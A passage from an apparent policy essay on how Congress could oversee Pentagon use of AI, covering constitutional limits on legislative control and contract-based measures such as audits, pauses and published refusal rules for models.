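Congress also cannot keep control over how a law is carried out after passing it. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber may not cancel an executive decision by its own vote. O'Keefe's proposal avoids this problem because each deployment would require a new law, which the president could sign or veto. In 1986 the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A technical office inside Congress could therefore inspect an AI system and publish its findings, but could not order the Pentagon to switch the system off.

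A president may also ignore a law on constitutional grounds, and a court might never hear a case about it. Penalties for vendors would help, since a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on a president's theory of executive power.

### What could start without a new law

O'Keefe's approval process, a special court, criminal penalties and a board that can demand documents from agencies all need a statute. A duty to notify Congress also needs one to prevent the next president from canceling it.

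The Pentagon and its suppliers could agree on audits and an arbitrator in their next contracts. The defense secretary could order an automatic pause on large searches, a minimum review time for targets, and a register of AI programs. A supplier could train a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders and publish the rules it used, ideally with the Pentagon's prior agreement.

Some institutions have grown from agreements like these. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member that failed an examination. Laws on supervision came later. But those banks had a strong reason to cooperate, because a panic at one could ruin the rest. The Pentagon loses little when a supplier cannot detect misuse, and may prefer this, so it is unlikely to agree to outside audits unless Congress makes some of its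 AI funding depend on them.
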